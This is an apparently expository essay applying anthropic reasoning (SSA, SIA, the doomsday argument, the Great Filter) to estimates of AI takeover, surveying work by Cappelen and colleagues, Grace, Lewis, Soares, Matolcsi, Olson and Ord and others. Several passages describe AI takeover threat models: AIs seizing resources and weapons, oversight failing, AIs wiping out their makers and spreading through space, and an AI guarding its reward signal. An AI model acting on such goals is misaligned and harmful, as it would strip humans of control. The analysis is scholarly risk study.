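If no computer could run an AI capable of overpowering its makers, that technical barrier would exist in every branch and on every planet with our physics. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that there is such a barrier, partly because the AIs might not need to be smarter than us. Millions of AIs with roughly human abilities could be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Researchers could reach any such barrier sooner in some branches than in others, but this matters little over the few thousand years the paper considers.

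Whether a ban comes in time varies between universes. In the paper, governments might agree to a ban after careful reflection, because AIs persuaded them, or because of an accident. The accident route depends heavily on luck. The accident would have to be big enough to frighten governments but leave enough of humanity to benefit from the ban. People would also have to blame the AI, and engineers would have to lack an easy fix. One of the paper's examples is the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. In a branch where the Hindenburg landed safely, airships may have lasted longer.

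But whether a ban happens also depends partly on factors that are the same in every universe. AI developers are in a race in which the winner takes the rewards and everyone bears the risk. If such races nearly always prevent bans, few civilizations will get one, whatever accidents they have. A person can therefore be unsure both whether a ban will happen here and how often bans happen across universes.

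The difficulty of alignment is mostly the same in every universe. Cappelen and colleagues argue that resources and power are useful for almost any goal, so even AIs that are indifferent to people would have reasons to come into conflict with them. If they are right, this applies in every universe. They add that an indifferent AI that flew off into space and left us alone would solve the problem only briefly, because the companies would go back to working on AIs they could exploit. The goals a particular AI ends up with do vary between universes, and could depend on chaotic details of its training, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests.

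Oversight also involves both kinds of risk. How reliable monitoring can become is the same in every universe, but whether one company's staff notice a rogue system in time varies between them. The paper's outlook on reliability is pessimistic, because monitoring would have to work for thousands of years and would always depend on something fallible.

The paper treats the four as layers of safety and assesses each assuming the earlier ones have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives technical barriers a 10% chance of preventing a takeover, a ban 20%, alignment 30% and oversight 20%. She would then put the probability of takeover at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40%.

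For simplicity, suppose technical barriers and alignment are entirely shared, and bans and oversight are entirely local. Then there is a 37% chance that a barrier or easy alignment saves every civilization. Otherwise every civilization has to rely on a ban or oversight, and 64% of them fall to their AIs. So she is certain that the share of civilizations that fall is either 0% or 64%, but her credence that ours will fall is still about 40% (0.63 × 64%).

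### Doomsday with many civilizations

The doomsday argument changes if many civilizations exist. Suppose that, out of a thousand civilizations, 300 fall to their AIs after 10¹¹ people have been born, while each of the other 700 has a total of 10¹⁴ people. Someone who knew only that she was one of these people would be almost certain that she lived in one of the 700, which contain 99.96% of everyone. Then she learns that she is among the first 10¹¹ people of her own civilization. Every civilization has exactly 10¹¹ such people, so 30% of them live in civilizations that will fall. Under both SSA and SIA, her credence in takeover should therefore be 30%, and she has learned nothing new about the share of civilizations that fall from her birth rank.

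Under SSA, this result depends on including the people of other civilizations in the reference class. If the class includes only the people of one's own civilization, the original argument still applies.

In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) accept that the original argument fails for this reason. They argue that inflation, the theory that the universe began with a burst of extremely rapid expansion, implies a universe with many civilizations. But nobody knows what share of them last. If most lasted and grew enormous, a random person would probably live late in the history of a huge civilization. We find ourselves early, which they take as evidence that almost all civilizations are short-lived. They call this "universal doomsday". It gives us no reason to think our civilization is worse off than others, but if nearly all civilizations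 end early, ours probably will too.

*The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (Gerig 2012) points out a flaw in that paper, which applies Bayes' rule directly to the frequency of short-lived civilizations. A person should instead revise her credence in different theories about that frequency. The difference matters when she already knows the frequency. If she knows that exactly half of all civilizations are short-lived, learning her birth rank should not persuade her that the figure is 99.9%.

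Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, then worked out the mathematics. They consider civilizations that end early for any reason, but the formula is the same if takeover is the only danger. Let s be the share of civilizations that fall to their AIs, and let R be the size of a civilization that lasts divided by the size of one that falls. In the two histories, R is 10¹⁴/10¹¹, or 1,000. If the size of a fallen civilization is the unit, the average size is s + (1 − s)R. Only one unit of this consists of people as early as us, so under SSA

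probability of being early, given s = 1 / (s + (1 − s)R).

Now suppose that s is either 10% or 90% and that these are equally likely, so the credence in takeover starts at 50%. The chance of being early is 1 in 900.1 if s is 10%, and 1 in 100.9 if s is 90%. The second is 8.9 times as large, which raises the credence in the 90% share from one half to about 90%. The new credence in takeover is

0.899 × 90% + 0.101 × 10% ≈ 82%.

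With only one history, the same starting point led to 99.9%. The shift is smaller here because even if 90% of civilizations fall, the remaining 10% contain nearly all the people who ever live, so being early is unlikely either way. The answer would still be 82% if the surviving civilizations were larger, with R at a billion instead of a thousand. A person who started from the same even odds and learned that one civilization picked at random had fallen to its AIs would also arrive at 82%.

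How far SSA moves the estimate depends on what the person believed about the share. All four rows below start from a 50% credence in takeover.

| Belief about the share that falls | Takeover under SSA | Takeover under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% or 90%, equally likely | 82% | 50% |
| Anything from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | 86% | 50% |
| 0% or 100%, equally likely | 99.9% | 50% |

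The uncertainty is entirely local in the first row and entirely shared in the last. When it is entirely shared, every civilization has the same fate, and the original doomsday argument applies in full. Gerig and colleagues also note that other civilizations weaken the argument only if their fates can differ from ours.

If the number of civilizations is the same for every value of s, then so is the number of people in our position, and SIA gives 50% in every row. The three physicists disagree about SIA, and they worked out what follows if it is false.

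The same calculation applies to the four layers of safety. If technical barriers and alignment are shared and the other two layers are local, SSA raises a person's credence in takeover from 40% to 53%. If all four layers were shared, her credence would rise to 99.9%. If all four were local and she were sure of her percentages, it would stay at 40%. So a follower of SSA needs both an overall figure for takeover risk and an estimate of how much of her doubt is about facts that are the same in every universe.

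### How much the prior matters

The third row of the table uses a prior that Gerig and colleagues consider reasonable for someone who knows little about the dangers. With this prior, the chance that a civilization like ours lasts is 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is 14% for an R of a thousand, 7% for a million and 5% for a billion. Under the original argument, the chance would be about one in R.

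The result gets worse if there are several dangers. Suppose there are N independent dangers, and for each one the share of civilizations that survive it is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The chance of surviving them all is 1/2ᴺ before taking birth rank into account and roughly N!/(ln R)ᴺ after, as long as ln R is much larger than N. With two dangers and an R of a million, the chance falls from 25% to about 1%. Several dangers might describe AI better than a single one, because each new generation of systems may pose a new danger.

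Unlikely but very gloomy theories also have a large influence. Suppose someone is 99% sure that half of all civilizations fall to their AIs, and gives 1% to the theory that all of them do. With an R of 1,000, her credence in the second theory rises from 1% to 83%, and her credence in takeover from just over 50% to 92%. Gerig and colleagues have a more extreme case. If there is one chance in a million that only a billionth of civilizations grow large, then our own chance of doing so is at most one in a thousand. (This needs an R of a billion or more, since SSA can't raise the odds of any theory by more than a factor of R.)

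They also compare two priors for the number of dangers, assuming that half of all civilizations survive each one. The first falls off like a bell curve, so very large numbers of dangers are extremely improbable, while the second falls off more slowly. Under both, the chance of lasting starts at about 40%. (The paper prints about 80%, but its formulas give half that.) If R is a billion, SSA lowers the chance to about 2% under the first prior and about four in a million under the second.

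This is a serious problem for anyone using the argument. Two people could agree that the chance of takeover is about 50% and get very different answers because one gives slightly more credence to a theory on which almost nobody survives. There is hardly any evidence about whether that credence should be one in a thousand or one in a million.

The choice of reference class still matters. The table leaves out AIs. If they count, and each takeover is followed by 10¹⁷ of them, an early position is evidence that few civilizations fall. If the share that falls is either 10% or 90%, the credence in takeover drops from 50% to 18%, compared with 0.1% for a single history. Having many civilizations makes the disagreement between the two classes smaller, but counting AIs still lowers the credence in takeover, while leaving them out raises it.

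The argument is also not specific to AI, because it raises the estimated share of civilizations that end early, whatever the cause. If AIs cause half of all early endings, the shift from 50% to 82% in the second row raises the credence in AI takeover only from 25% to 41%.

AI seems a better candidate than most dangers for a risk that civilizations share, because any technological civilization might build it, whereas a war between two particular states could happen only here. Turchin, in *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, suggests that people who take doomsday arguments seriously should pay more attention to "universal risks", or choose some of their prevention methods at random. Random choice could help if most civilizations fail by following the same sensible-looking plan, but it would raise the number that survive only if the other plans were better on average.

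### A 20% chance and 20% of branches

The distinction between shared and local uncertainty has also come up in an argument over whether an AI that takes over would spare people. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, thinks it might if people in luckier branches had promised to simulate such AIs and reward the ones that behaved well. The promise would give an AI little reason to spare people if there were hardly any luckier branches, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks may be the case.

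Soares points out that a person can give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that 20% of the branches starting from here succeed. He guesses that the outcome is already "grossly overdetermined" in one direction or the other, and that we don't know which. Similarly, he says, we should probably put the chance that something can travel faster than light at more than one in a billion, but we don't think that one photon in every billion does.

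He illustrates how small the share could be with a calculation. Suppose humanity is going to fail, and success would take 75 coincidences, each a quantum event with even odds. The share of branches in which all 75 happen is

(1/2)⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³,

or about one part in 4 × 10²². The survivors would struggle to buy even one star for the losers, he says, if they offered all the matter they had. He later explained that he chose 75 because this is roughly where the survivors could no longer afford a star, and that it was not an estimate of how badly off we are.

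Matolcsi replied that he doesn't believe our chances are that small, even if the outcome is mostly settled. He also saw no reason to count only the branches that start from the present. One could count branches that start from 200 years ago, or all civilizations roughly like ours. Some of those would presumably be better organised than we are and could make the same promise.

In the comments, Matolcsi and Soares argued about how quickly branches come to differ. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that luck could matter so little over five years. An attack on Taiwan might halt chip development, for instance, and many other events that change nothing in computer science could still affect whether people solve alignment. Soares thought the points of no return might lie weeks, months or years before the end, but not decades. Over decades, quantum events change who is born, and 75 such events could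 produce quite a different set of people.

Matolcsi objected by applying this reasoning to Soares's own career. If Soares's conception depended on quantum events, and such events over the past fifty years could change humanity's chances by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then his whole career could make no more difference than that, and he would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria. Matolcsi also asked whether, if the chance had still been, say, one in a million forty years ago, he could simply appeal to people over forty to make the promise.

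Ryan Greenblatt quantified the first of these points. Suppose Soares thinks the probability of takeover would be 10⁻¹⁰ higher if he had never existed. A single quantum event about 35 years ago could have prevented his birth, so one event can change the risk by that much, which is more than a trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. Even in the last ten years, a few such events could have determined whether he caught an illness and lost a week of work. By the same reasoning, losing that week would change the risk by about 10⁻¹³.

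The argument works only against someone who is certain that the share of successful branches is tiny. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the outcome is finely balanced, so that one person's career changes the share of branches that succeed by one in ten thousand. In every other case her career changes nothing. Her expected effect is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰, the same as Greenblatt's figure, even though the outcome is almost certainly fixed. Greenblatt admitted that his calculation averaged over facts that are the same in every branch, and he wasn't sure how to correct this.

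Soares similarly said that his reason to work comes from the possibilities in which his choices make a difference, even if they are improbable. He guessed that if we are doomed, more than 75 events would have to change for us to be saved from here, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. Changing 75 events would very likely have been enough fifty years ago, but would very likely be far too few by the time people can hear the AIs' factories coming towards them.

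So the two disagree less than it first appears, because which facts are shared depends on where the branches begin.

| Fact | Branches from today | Branches from 200 years ago | Other civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard alignment is in principle | Same | Same | Same |
| Which companies lead in AI, and with what methods | Same | Differs | Differs |
| Whether an accident leads to a ban in 2030 | May differ | Differs | Differs |

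Counting branches from an early date seems reasonable for Matolcsi's promise, since the people who keep it need only be similar enough to us to think of doing so. But it gives no reason to lower an estimate of takeover in our own world. Suppose that AIs never take over in 60% of the branches that began 200 years ago, but in only 20% of those that have reached a position like ours. Someone who knows our position in 2026 should put the probability of takeover at 80%. The other branches include histories without computers, which she knows she doesn't live in.

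For the doomsday argument, though, the wide set is the right one if the reference class includes everyone in it. Our fate could already be settled without the original argument returning. If companies' choices years ago settled every civilization's future, and half of them chose badly, then the share is 50% and a person learns nothing from her birth rank. The original argument returns only if something common to all the civilizations has settled their fates the same way.

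### Credence as an expected share

The relation between a credence and a share can be written down exactly. Let s now be the share of branches with a takeover, among all those that fit everything a person knows. If she knew s, and had no reason to think her own branch unusual among them, her credence in takeover should equal s. Since she doesn't know it, she takes the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

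credence in takeover = sum of (credence that the share is s) × s.

In other words, her credence is the expected share. This holds even if the true share is certainly close to 0% or 100%. Suppose she has an 80% credence that AIs take over in all but 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches, and a 20% credence that they take over in practically none. Her credence in takeover is 80%, to more than twenty decimal places. It would also be 80% if she knew that AIs take over in exactly 80% of branches. Gerig and colleagues use the same average for civilizations before they bring in birth rank. (The share here is a share of measure, not a count of branches.)

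Soares's point is therefore no reason to raise or lower an estimate of takeover risk. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance can keep that estimate after coming to believe that the outcome is already settled, as long as she has learned nothing about what the outcome is.

The formula also shows that a 99% chance of annihilation guarantees only that the *expected* share of worlds with survivors is 1%. This could mean that 1% of worlds have survivors, or that there is a 1% chance that nearly all of them do. One participant in the LessWrong discussion overlooked the second possibility and claimed that a 99% chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1% of worlds. Another replied that this claim ignores our uncertainty about "deterministic processes that have already been set in motion".

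Some branch almost certainly has survivors, but the share of branches that do may be tiny. The same discussion considers a computer that gives a wrong answer only if cosmic rays flip 200 particular bits, each with a chance of 10⁻¹². Branches where this happens exist, but they make up only 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰ of the total. Branches that escape a nearly certain takeover could be strange as well as rare. A commenter on *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines one in which the first few researchers who work out how to build a dangerous AI all die of aneurysms, until the world notices and sets up a government to stop the research. The existence of such a branch is no reason to expect to be in it, unless one accepts quantum immortality, the idea that a person should expect to find herself only in branches where she lives.

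The formula also applies to deliberate splitting, which means using a quantum random number to choose between two policies so that different branches try different ones. If one policy is expected to prevent takeover in 60% of branches and the other in 40%, choosing between them with equal probability prevents it in an expected 50%. Splitting makes it more likely that at least some branches avoid takeover, but the expected share that avoid it can never be higher than with the better policy alone.

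Two people can expect the same share of universes to end in takeover and still disagree about how much the risk varies between them. Greenblatt puts the probability of takeover at about 35%. He also guesses that even if the facts about alignment fall in the worst tenth of possibilities, about 30% of the universes in a position like ours would avoid a takeover. He says he didn't think about these figures very carefully, but they imply that much of the risk varies between universes. Someone else might also say 35% but believe that either all civilizations fall or none do.

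These two people would make the same forecast today, but they should react very differently to news that another civilization had fallen to its AIs, since the second person would then be certain that ours will fall too. Their forecasts would also differ if they both followed SSA and left AIs out of the class. With an R of 1,000, Greenblatt's credence in takeover would rise from 35% to 39%, and the other person's to 99.8%. This assumes that Greenblatt's shares hold for every civilization in the class and that the share is the same across the other nine tenths of his possibilities. Under SIA, both would stay at 35%.

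## What other civilizations and an empty sky imply

Under SIA both estimates stayed at 35% because the calculation assumed that the same number of civilizations reach our stage regardless of how often their AIs later take over. That assumption may be false, because a civilization that spreads through space occupies planets where others would have arisen, so fewer civilizations reach our stage in a universe where most of them spread. If AIs that take over also spread, the number of people in our position depends on how often AIs take over, and SIA will change the estimate.

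Astronomers have found no sign of any such civilization, although our galaxy has billions of stars that are billions of years older than the Sun. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

### Where the filter lies

The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for the step or steps that stop nearly all lifeless planets from producing a civilization that spreads through space. Candidates include the origin of life, which is behind us, and a weapon that destroys every civilization that discovers it, which would be ahead of us. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu reduces the filter to two probabilities: the chance that a given star produces a civilization at our level, and the chance that such a civilization goes on to spread between galaxies. The empty sky suggests that their product is tiny, but it doesn't show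 which of them is small.

In March 2010 Katja Grace, who was writing an honours thesis on the question, argued that we can answer it with SIA. *SIA doomsday* (Grace 2010) compares three possible worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life. We are at the middle stage. In every world exactly one planet reaches the last stage, since we see nobody else but have no reason to think that stage impossible. The worlds differ only in where the other two planets stop.

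| Where two of the three planets stop | Planets at first stage | At our stage | At last stage | Total | Credence after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Between our stage and the last | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 60% |

The worlds start out equally likely. Grace first weights them by their total populations, which gives 3:5:7, and then takes into account that we are at the middle stage, which leaves 1:1:3. This raises the credence that the filter is ahead of us from a third to 60%. Three planets is far too few. With a million planets in each world, and still only one that gets through, the ratio would be 1:1:1,000,000, and the same updates would lower our chance of reaching the last stage from about two in three to about three in a million.

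Xu's two probabilities lead to the same conclusion. Suppose their product is one in ten billion, and the chance that a star produces a civilization like ours could be anything from one in ten billion to one, with every power of ten equally likely. SIA multiplies the credence in each value by that value. This puts 90% of the credence on values above one in ten, which would make the chance that such a civilization goes on to spread less than one in a billion. In practice the shift stops a little short of this, because we would have noticed civilizations around every tenth star. Grace, in a passage that Xu quotes, says that a person could start with one chance in a billion that half the filter is ahead, otherwise expect at least one civilization in ten to get through, and still end up fairly confident that the large filter is ahead.

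SIA protects us from the doomsday argument when the hypotheses differ only in how many people live later. Grace's worlds differ in how many people live at our own stage, and SIA favours the worlds with more of them. This explains why SIA can't get around the filter version too, which she asks about in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*.

Other rules often lead to the same conclusion. Grace explains in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her thesis, that Neal's method of conditioning on everything one knows gives much the same result as SIA. The result under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class includes later people who have got past the dangers, SSA favours a large filter between us and them, which is the doomsday argument. If it also includes creatures at earlier stages, SSA favours a small filter between those creatures and us. Grace (2010),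 in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, concludes that we should raise our estimate of extinction risk as long as we are confident that one of these rules is correct.

But extinction is only one way of failing to spread. A civilization could also live happily on one planet until its star died, or find that travel between stars is impossible. The argument is about silent ends, meaning all outcomes, good or bad, in which a civilization never visibly expands.

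### Two objections to Grace's argument

In *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, Brian Tomasik raised an objection that he later withdrew. He pointed out that a person knows much more than her stage of development. She also knows her planet's mass, its distance from its star and much of its history, and only one planet within any reasonable distance fits that description. Every hypothesis on which she exists therefore implies exactly one civilization like hers nearby, so SIA seems to give no reason to favor one of these hypotheses over another.

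The mistake was to assume that she exists. In Tomasik's correction, there are four planets, including Earth, and life on Earth is certain to lead to her. She has a one in four chance of existing if the filter is early and only one of the planets has life, but she is certain to exist if the filter is late and all four have life. Her existence therefore favors the late filter by a factor of four, even though there is at most one of her under either hypothesis.

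Stuart Armstrong's objection, that the argument ignores time, is harder to dismiss. He had told Grace that he could see no flaw in the argument, but he changed his mind in *SIA won't doom you*. An empty sky would be no evidence of a filter if we had appeared two thousand years after our galaxy formed, since we would probably be the first, but it would be overwhelming evidence if we had appeared after a trillion years. SIA favours worlds with many civilizations at our level *now*, and some of those worlds have no filter. In Armstrong's example, life everywhere takes billions of years to get started, nothing ever stops it, and the galaxy is now full of civilizations that have all just reached our level. He admits that this is very unlikely, and he expects SIA to favour late filters on the whole, but he says nobody has shown that it does.

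A commenter replied that such a world needs a remarkable coincidence. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization could cross our galaxy in about a million years. So all of these civilizations would have to reach our level within roughly a million years of each other, after more than ten billion years in which none did. This seems a good reply for one galaxy. But the distances between galaxies are much greater, so civilizations in different galaxies could reach our level hundreds of millions of years apart without having met. This is why later models include when civilizations appear and how fast they expand.

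### Whether AI takeover could be the filter

If something ahead of us stops nearly every civilization, AI is an obvious candidate. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) asks how this possibility should change the way intelligence professionals rank catastrophic risks.

The Great Filter is whatever explains why we see no lasting, expanding life. Gregory Lewis's *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that unfriendly AI can't be the explanation. The idea comes from Hanson, who remarked in parentheses that the disaster ahead couldn't be an unfriendly super-AI, "because that should be visible". An AI that wiped out its makers and then used the matter and energy of other stars would itself be lasting, expanding life. If many civilizations had ended this way, we would see their AIs, or the AIs would have reached us and we wouldn't be here.

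Lewis concludes that two common beliefs, that the filter is ahead of us and that AI is the main danger, are in tension. If the filter is ahead, most civilizations at our stage must end without producing anything visible, so the more confident someone is of this, the less she should expect AI to be the main danger. Someone who is sure that AI is the main danger should think that most of the filter is behind us. A reader of Grace's thesis summary concluded that AI deserves less concern, relative to other dangers, than people had thought.

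In the discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody at the Singularity Institute had ever thought AI was the filter. He had co-founded the institute, which then worked mainly on the dangers of AI. He suspected, and hoped, that civilizations are rare for some reason nobody has identified. Lewis allows for this too. If a planet had one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life had one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of AI, the sky would be empty and AI would still be extremely dangerous.

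AI takeover could still be the filter if AIs took over and then stayed at home. A commenter on Lewis's post suggested, for instance, that an AI whose only goal was to keep its own reward signal at the maximum would leave no trace outside its solar system. This could describe some AIs, but it would have to describe practically all of them for takeover to be the filter. Cappelen and colleagues' point that resources are useful for almost any goal counts against that, since even this AI could protect its reward signal better with more material and fewer rivals. If even one takeover in a thousand led to expansion, staying at home would account for only a factor of a thousand, and the filter may need a factor of ten billion.

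Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026) offers a different reason why we see no machines from other civilizations. Dougan argues that medicine and contraception lead every intelligent species to have fewer children until it dies out. In his account, machines take over more of the work, but they remain tools and stop running once their owners are gone. He infers that machines will never become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonizing the galaxy. This inference is weak because a self-copying probe could spread without being conscious. Conscious machines could also be common among civilizations and still go unseen if civilizations are extremely rare.

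AIs might also expand without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that what we see in the sky is evidence against civilizations that visibly use the energy of whole galaxies, but doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines. If the quiet machines take over planets where life would have arisen, our existence still limits how many there can be, whatever telescopes find. If they leave such planets alone, neither the sky nor our existence is evidence against them, and there could have been AI takeovers all around us. Yudkowsky mentioned a related possibility, in which some earlier civilization's AI lets species develop as far as ours but stops them from colonizing galaxies.

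### Expansion too fast to see

Lewis's argument also assumes that we would have time to see the AIs coming. An AI that crossed our galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light would take 100,100 years to travel 100,000 light-years, so it would arrive only a century after the first light from its departure. Civilizations at our stage would almost never be looking during that century. They would see an empty sky until shortly before they were destroyed, even if every older civilization had lost control of its AI.

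The reply in the same discussion is that speed explains why we can't see the AIs but not why we are here. If intelligent life were common and its AIs spread this fast, they would have filled most of the universe long ago, and nearly all civilizations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do. There would then be few people in our position, which counts against the hypothesis under SIA, and they would be unusual among people who see an empty sky, which counts against it under SSA.

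In 2023 *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* considered an extreme version of this idea, in which AIs can travel faster than light. The first AI to escape would occupy the whole universe, and no later civilization would ever exist. Every observer would then belong to the first civilization, or very nearly the first, and would see an empty sky. The post acknowledges that faster-than-light travel is probably impossible, and that a large enough universe would be too big even for such an AI to fill. It also notes that for us to be the first civilization anywhere, nearly 14 billion years after the Big Bang, the filter behind us would have to be extraordinarily strong.

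### An example with three outcomes

Suppose that every civilization at our stage has one of three futures: a silent end, expansion led by its founders, or expansion led by AIs that have taken control from them. Someone first gives these futures probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. She then accepts Grace's argument, which raises her probability of a silent end to 0.98. The argument applies equally to both kinds of expansion, so she divides the remaining 0.02 between them in the same proportions as before.

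| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Silent end | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Human-led expansion | 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| AI-led expansion | 0.3 | 0.0075 |
| AI-led share of all expansion | 37.5% | 37.5% |

AI-led expansion has become forty times less likely, as Lewis would predict, but so has human-led expansion. If any expansion from Earth happens, there is still a 37.5% chance that AIs will lead it. The argument is evidence about whether civilizations expand but hardly about who leads them when they do, so it gives her no reason to think that AI is easier to control than she thought before.

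Her estimate of takeover also depends on what happens in the silent ends. Some of them may be takeovers by AIs that stay at home, or by AIs that destroy everyone and then break down. If none are, the probability of takeover falls from 30% to 0.75%. If a tenth are, it falls from 32% to about 11%. If six in ten are, it rises from 42% to 60%. A filter ahead of us makes takeover more likely if AIs are in charge in a larger share of the silent ends than of the expansions, where their share is 37.5%, and less likely if the share is smaller. Lewis's argument gives a reason to expect a smaller share, which is that most AIs would want to expand, but astronomers can't check that claim because it is about the goals of AIs.

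### Dividing by the chance of expansion

The figure of 0.98 was arbitrary, but Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, show how such a figure follows from SIA. Their model has three unknowns: γ, the rate at which civilizations like ours appear in a given volume of empty space; q, the share of these civilizations that expand; and v, the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light.

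Each expanding civilization fills a growing sphere, and at speed v the sphere has v³ times the volume that light would have covered. If the civilizations appear at random places, the fraction of space that is still empty today is

empty fraction = e^(−γqv³s),

where s is a number that depends on when planets formed and how the universe has expanded. (Olson and Ord calculate it as about 1,268, with distances in billions of light-years and times in billions of years.) The number of civilizations in our position is proportional to γ times the empty fraction. Raising γ at first produces more civilizations like ours, but beyond a certain point the expanding ones leave no room for them.

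Nobody knows γ even roughly. Olson and Ord consider every power of ten from 10¹⁰ down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ equally plausible. Adding up the observers over this whole range gives each pair of q and v a weight under SIA of

weight ∝ 1/(q × v³ × s).

Since s is the same for every pair, it drops out, as do the details of the cosmology, including the date at which we appeared. That leaves the credence in each value of q divided by q, and the credence in each value of v divided by v³. Civilizations like ours can be very common before space fills up if few of them expand and the ones that expand do so slowly.

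SIA strongly favors lower values of v. Someone who starts with even odds between a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light and one of nine tenths should end up 99.9% sure of the lower one, because SIA shifts the odds by a factor of 9³, or 729. Olson and Ord regard this as a prediction that could prove SIA wrong, since engineers are already working on spacecraft meant to reach a fifth of the speed of light.

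To see the effect of dividing by q, suppose the person in the three-outcome example is 95% confident that 84% of civilizations expand, and gives the other 5% to a gloomy theory that only one in a thousand does. She starts with an 80% chance that ours will expand. Dividing by q favours the gloomy theory by 840 to 1, which raises its probability from 5% to about 98% and lowers the chance that we expand to about 2%. These are the numbers in the table above.

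As with the doomsday argument for many civilizations, the answer depends heavily on how much credence she initially gave to gloomy theories. If she had given this one 0.5% instead of 5%, her chance of expansion would be about 16%. If she had given 1% to a theory on which one civilization in a million expands, that chance would be about one in ten thousand.

The empty sky contributes almost nothing to this pessimism. Using Olson and Ord's range for γ, someone with the same beliefs who rejects SIA and takes her own existence for granted would put the chance of seeing no expanding civilization at about 88% if most civilizations expand and 91% if one in a thousand does. These figures are close because, over most of that range, nobody else would be in sight either way. The empty sky therefore raises her credence in the gloomy theory only from 5% to 5.1%. Xu makes the same point without numbers,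 arguing that an empty sky is weak evidence about the dangers ahead as long as civilizations may well be extremely rare. The jump from 5% to 98% comes from SIA, which rules out the values of γ that would make people like us rare.

Better telescopes would make little difference. In the model, if a search were certain to detect any expanding civilization whose light had reached us, and it found none, the factor of v³ would cancel. Credences about speed would return to where they started, because a fast civilization is harder to see but more likely to have arrived already. The factor of q would remain. Olson and Ord note that the estimate of q recovers only if humanity gets through the dangers and acquires the means to expand. By the formula, a civilization that expands must multiply its credence in each q by q, which undoes the division by q.

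The same formula can test whether an empty sky is evidence about who leads expansion. Suppose AIs expand twice as fast as their makers would have, so that each AI-led expansion fills eight times the volume. Suppose also that the AI-led share of expansions is equally likely to be 25% or 50%, for an average of 37.5%. SIA favours the lower share because it leaves more room for people like us, so the average falls to 34.5%. If astronomers had also completed a perfect search and found nothing, the average would return to 37.5%.

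The one exception is if human-led civilizations deliberately left young planets alone and kept out of sight, while AIs that had taken over occupied everything. Only AI-led expansion would then reduce the number of people like us, so SIA would count strongly against it. Someone who gave even odds to AI-led shares of 0.1% and 75% would end up with an average of about 0.2%. But she would have to be confident that people in charge of whole galaxies would treat strangers far better than AIs would, and that all their descendants would continue to do so for billions of years.

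### Models of when and how far civilizations expand

Several researchers have built more detailed models that take into account when we appeared. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from Carter's model, in which life must pass several "hard steps", each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes n hard steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilization as one that stays habitable for 5 billion. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear around them in the distant future, and we seem to be surprisingly early.

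Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. Expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, and after that no new ones can appear, so every civilization that arises in empty space has to arise early. The model needs three inputs:

- The number of hard steps comes from the Earth's history. Hard steps should be spaced about evenly, on average, across the 5.4 billion years for which the Earth is habitable. The 1.1 billion years that remain suggest about 4 steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life began suggest about 12. After some corrections they use 6, with a range of 3 to 12.
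- The rate at which expanding civilizations appear comes from our own date, on the assumption that it is a typical date for one to begin.
- The speed comes from the fact that we don't see any. Slow civilizations would cover large parts of our sky, whereas those within about 25% of the speed of light would more probably have arrived than be visible.

In the model, expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, each will end up with between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We can't infer from these estimates how dangerous our own future is, because civilizations like ours could be nearly as rare as the expanding ones. But if civilizations that never expand last a million years each, we should expect another to have existed in our galaxy only if a civilization's chance of going on to expand is below about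 one in ten thousand. Finding the ruins of one nearby would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that our own chance of expanding is low.

Lukas Finnveden's 2019 model uses SIA. Its inputs are the rate at which Earth-like planets form, a delay of about 4.5 billion years before a civilization appears, probes that travel at 80% of the speed of light, and extremely wide uncertainty about how often life begins. SIA favors hypotheses on which civilizations are as common as they can be without making it too surprising that none has reached our galaxy. Finnveden therefore expects other civilizations to have colonized 95% of the reachable universe by the time anyone from Earth could get there. Without us, others would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5%, leaving only about 1.5% of the reachable universe empty. He adds that most decision theories that avoid SIA recommend acting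 on the same picture.

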